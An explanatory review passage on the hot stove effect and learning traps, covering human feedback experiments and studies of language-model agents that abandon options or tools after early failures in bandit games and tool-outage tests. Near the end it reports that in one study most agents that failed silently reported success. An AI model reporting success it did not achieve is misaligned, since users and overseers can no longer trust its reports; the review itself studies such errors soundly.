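### Attempts to get people out

In the 2015 paper, Rich and Gureckis tried two remedies in computer simulations. One gave each bee its own markings, so that the learner would treat it more as an individual. The other hid a random feature on a quarter of the trials, which forced the learner to look at the rest. After four rounds, the markings helped only slightly and hiding features made performance worse. After 20 rounds, both helped, and the markings brought performance close to that with full feedback.

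Interventions worked less well on people than in the simulations. In the 2018 experiments, participants kept falling into the trap despite several interventions that should have made this less common. Fewer than a quarter of those with selective feedback learned the two-feature rule, while most of those with full feedback did.

Watching someone else seems to be only a partial substitute for full feedback. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) let people who were already trapped observe a partner who used the best rule. This freed a significant number of them, but most stayed trapped. An agent that reads the logs of a more successful agent could have the same difficulty, because it would have to infer the rule behind the other agent's choices.

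*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* describes studies of this kind of task in which preschoolers and early school-aged children explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the environment better. Exploring more isn't always the better policy, because children can miss out on rewards along the way.

### Losses and prior expectations

People may be cautious because they give losses more weight than gains, not because they don't see the results of options they avoid. Fazio and colleagues tested this by describing the bean game to some players as winning points and to others as not losing them. The gap between how well players learned the good and bad beans was the same in both groups. If players paid more attention to bad results, they should also have learned the bad beans better when they saw the results of every bean, including those they avoided, but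 they didn't.

A neural network, which has no feelings about losses, makes the same mistakes as people. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning* (2003), Eiser, Fazio and colleagues trained a small network on the bean task. When it got feedback on every bean, it learned to sort them without error. When it got feedback only on beans that it rated highly enough to "eat", it still recognised nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. After the researchers accounted for this gap, the network showed no further bias against unfamiliar beans. People did, so Fazio and colleagues think people start the game already inclined to give more weight to a resemblance to something bad than to something good.

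Losses still matter because they affect how often people try things. When bad beans brought larger losses, players accepted fewer beans and left more of their mistakes about good ones uncorrected. The false tips showed that prior expectations work the same way. Losses and prior expectations are therefore alternatives to selective feedback as explanations of where caution begins, but they can also combine with it.

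Rich and Gureckis extend their conclusion to machines in the 2018 paper, and in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* they argue that artificial learners face the same traps. The bean network supports this for one simple kind of learner. A language model that writes notes to itself learns very differently, so the claim needs to be tested separately for such models.

### The same test for an agent

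An experimenter could start copies of an agent with empty memories and give some of them selective feedback, which shows only the results of the tools they choose, and others full feedback, which also shows the results of the tools they reject. Full feedback requires a simulated environment where running the rejected tools does no harm.

A third set of copies should see as many results as the first, but for randomly chosen tools. Rich and Gureckis ran this control in simulation and found no bias, so the trap in their model came from which results were missing, not how many. The control is especially useful with language models because full feedback also lengthens the memory, and the extra text alone might change an agent's behaviour.

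The experimenter would ask each copy to estimate every tool's success rate before the first task and after the last. The first estimates would show any caution that comes from training, and the second would show what the agent believes about tools it no longer picks. The bean game showed why the experimenter should count errors about good and bad tools separately and include a few unfamiliar tools that resemble a failed one. To test the effect of written lessons, the experimenter could plant true and false notes, some praising a tool and some warning against it, and check whether false warnings outlast false praise.

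The tools should also fail at random, unlike the beans and bees. Rich and Gureckis write that the original hot stove effect, which involves a single option whose results vary by chance, has been "surprisingly difficult to produce in laboratory settings". The evidence from people that selective feedback does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that one unlucky result triggers that harm.

Finally, some agents should receive the missing results only after they have begun to avoid a good tool. The bean and bee experiments gave full feedback from the first trial, so they showed only that it can prevent an error. An agent that has already written "avoid direct deployment" needs to correct an existing error, and most of the trapped people in Budiono and colleagues' experiments did not correct theirs by watching somebody do better.

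## Language models choosing repeatedly between options of unknown quality

Researchers often use the *bandit task*, named after slot machines, when they want options that fail by chance, unlike the beans and bees in the experiments with people. A player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the chosen arm's payoff. Each arm has a fixed average payoff that the player doesn't know.

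Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested language models on a text version of this game in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* The prompt described five buttons and listed the results so far. The model named a button, a program drew the payoff and added it to the history, and the model chose again, usually for 100 rounds. One button paid out 60% of the time, and each of the other four paid out 40% of the time.

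The model carries only this history from one round to the next, so the history serves as its memory, but a program writes the records, and they are complete and accurate. Bandit experiments therefore test how a model acts on its records and leave out the step in which a model turns one failure into a general warning.

### Runs that never return to the best arm

A *suffix failure* is a run in which the player never chooses the best arm again after a given point. For a run R that lasts T rounds, SuffFail(t, R) is 1 if the player doesn't choose the best arm at all from round t to round T, and 0 otherwise. The average over N runs gives the frequency:

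SuffFailFreq(t) = (1/N) Σ_R SuffFail(t, R)

If this fraction is 0.5 for ten runs of 100 rounds with t = 50, then in five of the runs the player never chose the best button in the second half.

A greedy player that starts by pressing each button once can abandon the best button after one bad result. The best button pays nothing on its first press in 40% of runs. In 87% of those runs, at least one of the other four buttons pays on its first press. That button's average can never fall back to zero, while the best button's average stays at zero, so the player never presses the best button again. This alone causes failure in 35% of all runs. In 1,000 simulated runs, Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured suffix failures in 48% for the greedy player, compared with 1% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB (upper confidence bound), another method that explores on purpose.

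A suffix failure is weaker evidence with a language model, because the term also covers runs in which the model never tried the best arm and so never got a bad result from it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with up to 32 prompt designs. In the most basic set-up, GPT-4 had a suffix failure in five of ten runs. Some set-ups failed in the opposite way. When asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, GPT-4 kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had learned. The only set-up that worked used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's presses and average payoff, and a reminder to reason step by step. Replacing the summary with a raw list of results raised the suffix failure rate from 3% to 12% over 40 runs of 200 rounds.

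These failures did not all have the same cause. In the basic set-up, GPT-4 chose a button with the best record so far in only 52% of rounds, so low averages can't fully explain why it got stuck. When the prompt included the summary but no hint, and didn't let GPT-4 reason before choosing, it chose such a button in 99% of rounds and had a suffix failure in six runs out of ten. The hot stove effect predicts this second pattern. But both results come from only ten runs each, with a model from 2023.

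### Training that raises payoffs and abandons good arms

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained the small model Qwen 2.5 on bandit games to lower its *regret*, the payoff a player loses compared with always choosing the best arm. One version learned from worked examples of UCB calculations. The others learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was the payoff itself, a score based on regret, or a point for each choice that matched UCB's.

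The table shows results for the version with 7 billion parameters over 64 runs of 300 rounds. It counts suffix failures from round 150.

| Player | Average payoff | Choices of the best arm | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded with payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for low regret | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
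| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training raised payoffs in every version, but every trained version sometimes abandoned the best arm permanently, which the untrained model never did. However, the untrained model kept choosing other arms even when there was good evidence that they were worse. The counts are small, as 9.4% is six runs out of 64, compared with three for UCB.

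The version rewarded for matching UCB gives a rare look at how a model comes to abandon an arm. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average, proportional to √(log t / n), where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the player has tried that arm. The bonus of a neglected arm grows as the rounds go by, so UCB eventually returns to it. In 98% of its written reasoning, the trained model used √(log(n + 1) / n) instead. This bonus doesn't change while the model ignores the arm. With the multiplier of 0.5 that the teacher used, an arm tried once gets a UCB bonus of 0.99 at round 50 and 1.19 at round 300, but the trained model's formula gives 0.42 at both. One bad payoff can therefore put an arm out of reach for as long as another arm keeps its lead. (The model also made many arithmetic errors, so the formula describes its choices only roughly.)

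In a similar experiment, reinforcement learning made models explore more. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, trained Google's Gemma 2 models, which initially explored too little. Before training, the largest model tried only 65% of the arms on average when given ten arms and 50 rounds. Qwen, by contrast, had initially explored too much. Training may push a model toward whatever strategy earns the most reward over the length of the training games, and in short games that often means giving up on an arm early.

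### Small early differences that become fixed preferences

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), whose work on payoffs that switch came up earlier, also studied games with fixed payoffs in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They told each of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 that it was a space explorer looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every condition and could answer only with a single letter. The conditions varied two settings that control how random a model's output is. One is temperature, and at 0 the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

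In the first version of the game, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, so neither was better. The models almost always visited X first. At temperature 0, DeepSeek then made at least 80% of its choices on one planet in 97% of games, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini changed planet only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 9%. People playing the same game in an earlier experiment split their choices about evenly.

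The favoured planet was not always X. At temperature 0, Gemini chose Y 39% of the time, although nearly every game began at X. Since the model's answers were almost deterministic at this setting, the games must have diverged mainly because of their payoffs. In some games, the model presumably switched to Y after a bad start on X and stayed there. Early bad results therefore seem to matter, but later ones hardly do, because once the model settled on a planet, it stayed even though three visits in four found nothing. It lost nothing by avoiding the other planet here, so its lasting preference was not unwarranted caution.

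In the second version, X paid out 75% of the time and Y 25%. At temperature 0, the models chose X in 95–98% of rounds. The first visit to X fails in a quarter of games, so if one failure made a model avoid X permanently, X could have received only about 75% of choices. This is good evidence against a strong hot stove effect in an easy game. But X was also the planet the models tended to visit first, and Wang and colleagues report no condition in which Y was better.

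Raising the temperature to make choices more random did not produce sensible exploration. At the highest temperature, Gemini left a planet after 51% of its losses and earned 50 payoffs per game instead of 74.

To explain these patterns, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model that updates its estimates by the same rule as Denrell's learners that favour recent payoffs. The newest payoff had a weight of only 0.09 to 0.22 when the planets were equal, while the parameter for how strictly choices follow the estimates was at the highest value the fit allowed. Learning slowly but choosing strictly by the estimates would turn a small early lead into a fixed habit. But the model has no separate term for repeating the last choice, so it would describe plain repetition in the same way.

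### Sticking with one of two colleagues

Agents increasingly hand work to other agents and must learn which ones are reliable. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this into a bandit task in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* An agent had to pass simple arithmetic questions to either Peer A, which answered correctly 60% of the time, or Peer B, which answered correctly 50% of the time. Before each of 50 rounds, the agent read how often it had asked each peer and how often each had been right. The prompt also included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

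Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did 30 runs. In most runs, the agent chose Peer A almost never or almost always, and in many it stuck with the worse peer. The choices were just as polarised when both peers were equally good. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but still often settled on one peer.

Qwen often gave nearly every question to Peer A, even when A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%. Choi and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to early results, which could be true. If the agent asks each peer once, both fail in 45% of runs. If it then keeps asking A until A gets a question right, A's record will be above zero while B's is still 0% from a single try. An agent that always picks the peer with the better record would then never go back to B. But Qwen would behave the same way if it preferred the peer named first, or the letter A. Swapping the names would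 show which explanation is right, and Choi and colleagues don't report trying this.

They did test whether help with exploring prevents the problem. In this test, A was right 60% of the time and B 40%. With the usual prompt, Qwen gave B most of the last ten questions in 50% of runs, which is no better than picking a peer by coin toss and keeping it. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this share to 23.3%. When an external calculator supplied the UCB scores and Qwen only had to act on them, the share fell to 0%. Extra tries of the neglected peer prevented the error, as the hot stove account predicts. But the agents had this help from the first round, so the test doesn't show that they could correct a preference they had already formed.

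### Bad luck, names, position or habit

To show that bad results cause lock-in, an experimenter has to rule out the other explanations, and a few studies have isolated one or two of them.

To isolate the effect of repetition, Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models invented records of a game with ten possible actions, in which the same action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose the action with the highest rewards instead. Copying its own past actions could therefore explain why a small model locks into one choice, but is less likely to explain it in a larger model.

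Larger models can still persist with an earlier choice, though. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a fishing game in which players chose one kind of animal to fill a net with and could later switch to another. GPT-5 was as good as people at choosing the best option once it switched, but it kept its earlier choice for longer and filled fewer nets. An agent with this habit would keep using a failing tool, which is the opposite of giving up after one failure.

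The names of the options can matter more than their rewards. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three arms and changed only the labels, shuffling the order before each run. In the main comparison, each arm's reward was fixed, so unlucky draws could not mislead a model. They measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the labels were random strings, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, about the same as UCB. When the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", it scored 0.79. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored only 0.27 with the same misleading labels, but misleading names for items of clothing raised its score to 0.56.

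A stored lesson works much like such a label. "Direct deployment is unreliable" labels a tool as bad, and that label might keep an agent from using the tool even when the agent's records of past results suggest the tool is reliable.

Austin and colleagues also tested directly whether a bad result makes a model switch options. They forced its first choice, set the payoff between −2 and 2, and recorded when the model first chose another option. Qwen3 and OLMo, an open model, were far more likely to switch immediately after a negative payoff. In Gemini, the effect appeared only in the clothing task. A bad first result can therefore make a model less likely to choose an option again, at least on the next turn, but the test doesn't show whether the model ever returns to it.

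The models tried more of the three arms when all of them gave negative payoffs than when all gave positive ones, even though the gaps between the arms were the same. A model that has had only bad results keeps trying other arms and may find the best one that way. A mediocre positive payoff can be worse for exploration because the model may keep choosing the arm that gave it.

The influence of position is harder to remove. In a card game in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), the model's first choices strongly favoured certain decks. Shuffling the decks during the game only weakened the influence of their order, though the model still learned from its results.

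Leaving an option after losses can also be the right choice. In the Iowa Gambling Task, some decks of cards offer large wins but lose money in the long run. According to *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini models all scored well above people on this task. A high score requires avoiding bad decks, so it is little evidence of whether a model would return to a good deck after an unlucky draw.

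No study in this group combines random payoffs, swapped names and positions, and a comparison of runs in which the best option started well with runs in which it started badly. Part of that comparison could be made without a new experiment, because Wang and colleagues have published the record of every run. Anyone could sort the games by their first few payoffs and check which planet the model was choosing at the end of each.

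### Misleading data that the agents did not create

Selective feedback is a special case of *selection bias*, in which the cases someone sees differ systematically from those they don't. The hot stove effect occurs only when the learner's own choices cause the difference.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models design drones for dangerous missions. Each model could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the game tested on 1,000 drones. The model could inspect damage only on drones that came back. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy find a drone, so most survivors have broken antennas. A model that mistakes this damage for a weakness will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones.

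Balanced sampling, which removes this bias from the data, raised the survival rate by 8.7 percentage points (from 63.8% to 72.5%) for agents that acted step by step, and by 7.2 points (from 65.4% to 72.6%) for models that received all the data at once and submitted a single design. The paper suggests that the agents gained more because their early mistakes had led them to collect further misleading data.

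Most of the harm can't have come from the agents' choices. The game hides lost drones whatever the agent does, and models that chose no batches lost nearly as much. Only the 1.5-point difference between the two groups could reflect a feedback loop, and even that is uncertain because the groups also had different tools and instructions. A fairer test would give one agent the data produced by another agent's choices. If the loop matters, the agent that chose for itself should do worse.

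The designs agents tried are also ambiguous evidence. In 74.4% of 504 sessions, an agent used at most two settings for at least one of the drone's seven parts. This might be premature commitment, but a careful experimenter would also hold some parts constant to find out what the others do. In 9.7% of sessions, agents found a good antenna setting and then abandoned it. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 saw 70% of its drones survive with the right setting and still submitted a worse one.

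### Newer models err in both directions

Recent models reason at length before they choose, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that 92% of reasoning models' traces mentioned exploring. But how strongly a trace expressed an intention to explore did not correlate with two measures of how new the model's next choice was, and correlated only weakly with a third. Reasoning also kept the models closer to options they had already tried. The models did act on their intentions to explore, but a model that sets out to explore may still gain little new information.

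The best test of newer models is a simulated laboratory. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 possible proteins. Each measurement had a typical error of about 7%, and the models could either measure a new candidate or repeat an old measurement. Karim and Keon compared the models with a simple scripted rule that tried small changes to its best candidate and sometimes measured that candidate again. They ran the test on an artificial set of proteins and on real ones, including GB1. The best possible final pick scores 8.76 on both sets in the table.

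| Player | Repeats, artificial set | Final pick | Repeats, GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek spent most of their measurements on candidates they already knew. On GB1, DeepSeek measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates in a whole campaign. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite fault on the artificial set, where it often picked a winner on the strength of one lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to a sensible balance and did slightly better than the scripted rule on GB1, although that lead is uncertain. (Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of repeats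 after the fact to suit each set, an advantage the models didn't have.)

When Karim and Keon made every reading exact, three of the models still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats, so bad luck doesn't explain the repetition. A running summary of past readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, so poor record-keeping wasn't the main cause either. A list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, and on GB1 it raised the quality of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and DeepSeek's final picks most of the way to the scripted rule's. Karim and Keon conclude that these models run out of new candidates worth trying. The simulator had rejected most of the new candidates the models proposed, so past rejections may also have made them less likely to propose more.

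A list of this kind might help an agent that has stopped looking for new tools, but it would not get an agent to retry a good tool that failed on its first use, because the agent has already tried that one.

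## Tools that stop working and later work again

A tool that breaks and is later repaired is a good test of whether an agent retries something that failed. The agent is right to avoid the tool until it is repaired, and the experimenter knows exactly when that happens.

### Three groups of interchangeable tools

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents had to schedule meetings using three groups of five tools for finding a free slot. All 15 tools took the same inputs and did the same job under different names, but only one group worked at a time. Calling a tool from either of the other groups returned a bare failure message. The agents wrote no notes but could see the whole session, so that history served as their memory, as in the bandit experiments.

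A session lasted 90 turns. The tools in group A worked during turns 1–15, and those in group B worked during turns 16–40. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways. In one branch A worked again (ABA), in another B kept working (ABB), and in the third C worked for the first time (ABC). After turn 65, ABA and ABC each split into three in the same way. No message announced any change.

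The branches share their first 40 turns, so differences between them come from which group works or from randomness in a model's output. The control, ABB, measures how often an agent misses the working group when nothing has changed.

Ye ran this tree 16 times with each of four models. The table shows the share of turns 41–65 on which the agent did not call the working group at all.

| Model | B goes on working (ABB) | A works again (ABA) | C works for the first time (ABC) |
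|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |

### Going back to a group that had failed

In the ABA branch, only DeepSeek missed the working group more often than in its control. Gemini's result was poor, at 17%, but it did no better when nothing changed.

The zeros for MiMo and GPT-5.5 are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of these agents had never left A. On turns 36–40, when only B worked, MiMo sent B an average of 41% of its calls and GPT-5.5 sent 52%. In one session that Ye prints, MiMo called A twice and B once on each of these turns. An agent that keeps calling a broken tool will notice the repair at once, but until then some of its calls fail on every turn. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in a smaller follow-up, also spread its calls over all three groups while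 only C worked. When A recovered, Opus sent it 97% of its calls.

How widely an agent spreads its calls depends partly on how developers describe the tools. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 groups per turn when they were presented as rival providers. An agent that treats its tools as rivals therefore wastes fewer calls but learns less about the ones it isn't using.

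DeepSeek and Gemini are more informative because they had usually moved to B. In 12 of DeepSeek's 16 runs and 10 of Gemini's, at least 80% of the calls on turns 36–40 went to B. After A recovered, DeepSeek called it again on three quarters of the turns. On the rest it apparently stayed with B, which had just stopped working. Ye sorted the turns on which agents missed the working group by where they went instead, and DeepSeek almost never turned only to a group that had never worked, which leaves B in this branch. So these agents were repeating calls that failed, rather than avoiding A because they had found something better.

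Another recovery comes later in the session, in the branch ABAB, where B works, fails for 25 turns and then works again. After this recovery, Gemini missed B on 42% of turns, compared with 1% in the matching control, where A went on working. This is the experiment's clearest sign of a model failing to return to a repaired tool. DeepSeek missed B on only 6% of turns, less than the 19% in its control. Presumably the runs that had stuck with B throughout its failure became right again without changing anything, so a good score after a repair doesn't show that an agent left and came back.

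### A group that had never worked

All four models missed C more often than A. This would be a hot stove effect only if the agents had tried C and seen it fail, and Ye does not report how many times they had called C before.

In the ABB control, where C never works, MiMo called all three groups on 18% of turns and GPT-5.5 on 16%. Conditions there were the same as on turns 16–40, so some of these agents had probably tried C before turn 40 and got a failure. DeepSeek and Gemini almost never called all three groups in the control, so they may not have tried C. The tools' names probably don't explain the pattern, at least for GPT-5.5, because when Ye gave the groups different roles in four further runs, the group that had never worked still received the smallest share of calls.

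A still had a record of success after 25 turns out of order, while C had none. A good early record therefore seems to count in a tool's favor even after later failures. The direct deployment tool in the earlier example failed on its first use, so it would have no such record to make the agent retry it.

### Telling the agent to switch

Ye also tested a remedy. An added instruction told the agent to keep using whichever tool had last succeeded, to switch to another group as soon as it failed, and not to mix groups. Eight runs per model had this instruction. The next table shows how often the agents missed C, averaged over the three branches in which C was the working group. (In one of these, C had already been working for 25 turns.)

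| Model | Usual prompt | Instruction to switch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 52% |

The instruction also changed how many calls GPT-5.5 wasted. Ye's overall score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

s_k is the share after change k, and K is the number of changes. An agent that always calls all three groups equally often scores 1/27 after three changes, although it can finish every task. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models' scores barely changed.

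One printed session shows the instruction at work. DeepSeek had been using only B tools. At turn 41 a B tool failed, so it tried an A tool, which also failed, and then a C tool, which worked. From then on it used only C tools.

This remedy takes effect only when the current tool fails. In the hot stove case, the agent has usually found a substitute that works tolerably, so nothing prompts it to look further. Suppose the deployment agent followed Ye's instruction to stay with whatever works. Manual upload works 90% of the time, so the agent would upload by hand for about ten weeks on average before a failure sent it back to the direct tool. If manual upload were slow but never failed, the agent would never retry the direct tool.

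Even when a tool fails, an agent may not look for another. In another printed session, DeepSeek settled on group A at the start and was still calling it when C became the working group. It noted "All failed", took some possible meeting times from a tool for comparing time zones, and drafted the email anyway. It did the same on each of the next 24 turns, apparently because the makeshift answer was good enough for it to stop looking.

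A more informative error message didn't help much either. In a small rerun, Ye had the failing tools return a message that they were temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 called all three groups less often, but its overall score did not improve. DeepSeek stayed with its early choice in two of four runs, as it had with the bare message.

### A second try straight away

An agent that avoids a tool for weeks must first have given up on it. When a brief fault makes a call fail, the agent may succeed by repeating the call and so have nothing bad to remember about the tool.

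*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether models retry failed calls, using simulated lookup tools for things like flights and parcels. Some calls failed with a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, and the right response was to repeat the call. When the error arrived in the usual way, as the tool's result, five of six open models repeated the call in only 0–37% of cases. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 98%.

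Woo and colleagues then removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's message, with the same error text. All six models now repeated the call in at least 95% of cases. So an agent's reaction to a single failure depends heavily on where the failure appears, which matters for any system that moves failures from the conversation into a memory.

The note didn't make the models better at telling temporary faults from permanent ones. An agent that is denied access should stop and tell the user, but with the note Qwen2.5-7B did so in only 30% of cases instead of 100%, and Qwen3-8B in 60%. Adding a sentence that identified the kind of error made both models stop correctly again. A system that gives such advice has to know both the kind of error and whether a retry is safe. Woo and colleagues point out that retrying a payment, for example, could charge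 the customer twice.

Like most tests of recovery from tool failures, this experiment covers only the agent's next step within the same task. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks with faulty tools, each with at least one way to reach the right answer, such as a retry or a fallback. The best model solved 51% of them. But how well an agent gets around a fault today is weak evidence of whether it will use the tool next month. An agent that switches smoothly to a fallback does well on such a test, but it may keep using the fallback and never find out that the original tool works again.

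### When the substitute is good enough

A system described by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyAct*, comes closer to the pure hot stove case. It chooses up to 15 tools to offer an agent for each task. To rank them, it multiplies each tool's similarity to the task by a reliability score r, which it carries over from one task to the next:

r = max(r_min, base(R) − penalty(C))

R is the tool's success rate over its recent calls, and base(R) falls below 1 when R is low. C is the number of failures in a row, and r_min is the lowest score the system allows. A tool with few calls keeps a score of 1, so one unlucky result can't demote it, whereas a lesson written after one failure could.

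One web search tool failed on all 38 calls because the search service was limiting requests. On a task about AI news, the system first ranked this tool near the top. The agent tried it, lost about three seconds, and finished the task with other news tools. On a similar task later, the tool dropped from 1st place to 18th, so the system no longer offered it. The agent again finished the task, this time without a failed call.

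Limits on requests often lift after a while. Xu and colleagues write that a demoted tool can recover if later calls succeed, but an agent can't call a tool it isn't offered. The tool's score depends on its most recent calls, however old they are, so waiting doesn't raise it. The system also keeps the tool's record when its specification changes. The system could still offer the tool for a task that it matches unusually well, or for one with so few candidates that the system offers them all.

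The first two links of the chain are easy to see here because the estimate is a stored number. Bad results lowered it, and the tool lost its place on the list. Xu and colleagues did not check whether the search tool ever worked again, so there is no evidence for the third link. Dropping the tool after 38 failures was sensible, and the scores helped overall. Using Claude Sonnet 4, the system solved 94% of tasks with the scores and 75% without them. But with three of the four models, the agent failed some tasks it had solved before. Xu and colleagues think this was probably because the system had demoted unreliable tools that had no substitute.

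Tests in which broken tools stay broken can't measure the harm of giving up on them. *RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) simulates a lasting outage of 30% of the tools that the test tasks needed. It compares its own ranking method with a blacklist that permanently excludes any tool after one failure. The blacklist chose broken tools least often, on 1.9% of steps compared with 2.9% for the ranking method. Because no tool recovered, the blacklist was never penalized for excluding a repaired one.

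Chen and Liao's method includes a bonus for uncertainty, which should encourage it to retry neglected tools, and gives old results less weight. But in the algorithm as printed, both updates apply only to the tool the agent has just used, so for the same request, a neglected tool's bonus is the same after a thousand steps as after one. The Qwen model that learned a faulty version of UCB had the same problem.

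### Finding out about a change

An agent that won't retry a tool could still learn from an announcement that the tool has been fixed. *Experience Rot* suggests that agents may not act on such an announcement, though the paper is about the opposite mistake, trusting a tool too much.

In these experiments, an agent first completed a task such as adding an event to a calendar. The service then changed one detail, for instance by renaming the field "attendees" to "guests". If the agent used the old name, the service accepted the request but stored the event without participants. When the documentation left out what the agent needed to know, agents with no experience of the service succeeded on 63% of tasks. Those with up-to-date experience succeeded on every task, and those with outdated experience succeeded on only 23%.

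An agent that overrates a tool keeps using it, so it should discover its mistake, but only if it can see that the tool has failed. This condition limits the asymmetry behind the hot stove effect. Here the failures were invisible, and nearly all the agents that failed reported success. One set of runs had complete documentation. In 97 of them, the agent wrote the old version and then read back what the service had stored, and 94 of those runs succeeded. Of the 184 runs in which the agent did not read it back, 183 failed.

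With complete documentation, announcing the change through a new version number and an update notice raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation first lowered success to 29% when placed in the system prompt, but raised it to 99% when placed right next to the request. These agents trusted the tool, so the results don't show how an agent with a stored warning would react to news of a repair. But they suggest that a line in a change log or the system prompt may not be enough.

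The source of an agent's history can change the result of such a test. With outdated experience, agents succeeded 88% of the time when the researchers had written the history and included a step that checked the result, compared with 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. The agents given the researchers' history had copied its checking step. A warning that a researcher plants in an agent's memory may likewise affect the agent differently from one it wrote after its own failure.

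For the deployment agent, an experimenter could break the direct tool for the first two weeks, repair it, and keep many copies of the agent running for a year. Copies started after the repair would show how often the model picks the direct tool without having seen it fail. Among the copies that saw the failure, the experimenter would break manual upload in week 20 for some and leave it working for the rest. If only the copies that lost manual upload went back to the direct tool, and they kept using it, then the warning alone was not enough to keep an agent away, and the others stayed away because they had a working substitute.

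## Lessons that language models write after a single failure

The agents in the bandit and tool-repair experiments worked mostly from plain records of what had happened. An agent that learns from experience also reads advice that a model has drawn from such records, and the advice can be wrong even when the records are accurate. After one failure, a model may write a lesson that blames a sound choice for a failure caused by bad luck. It may also note correctly that one thing failed, but then warn against many others that the agent has never tried.

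### A better tool that failed by chance

Nakayashiki built 256 artificial work settings to test how models handle bad luck. Each had a recurring task, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, and two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log listed 180 to 365 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%. The gap was always wide enough that one more result could not change which tool had the higher success rate.

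The experiment began with a scripted record of a run in which an agent read the log, chose the better tool because it was more reliable, and got a temporary error. A model read this record and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, a one-line note that the last run had failed, and the lesson. It had to name the tool it would call first in the next run, but no tool was run.

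Other sessions instead read an irrelevant note, or a lesson the model had written from a version of the run in which the tool worked. Nakayashiki fixed the analysis in advance, tested 11 models this way, and collected about 90,000 answers.

With the lesson from the failed run, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. With the irrelevant note or the lesson from the successful run, they did so in 0.4%. All of these sessions saw the same log and the same report of the failure, so the difference comes from the stored text. Nakayashiki measures it as

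effect = (L_f − L_s) − (I_f − I_s)

L is the share of choices that go to the worse tool when the model reads the lesson from the last run, and I is the share when it reads the irrelevant note. The subscripts f and s show whether the last run failed or succeeded. Using the averages, the effect is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points.
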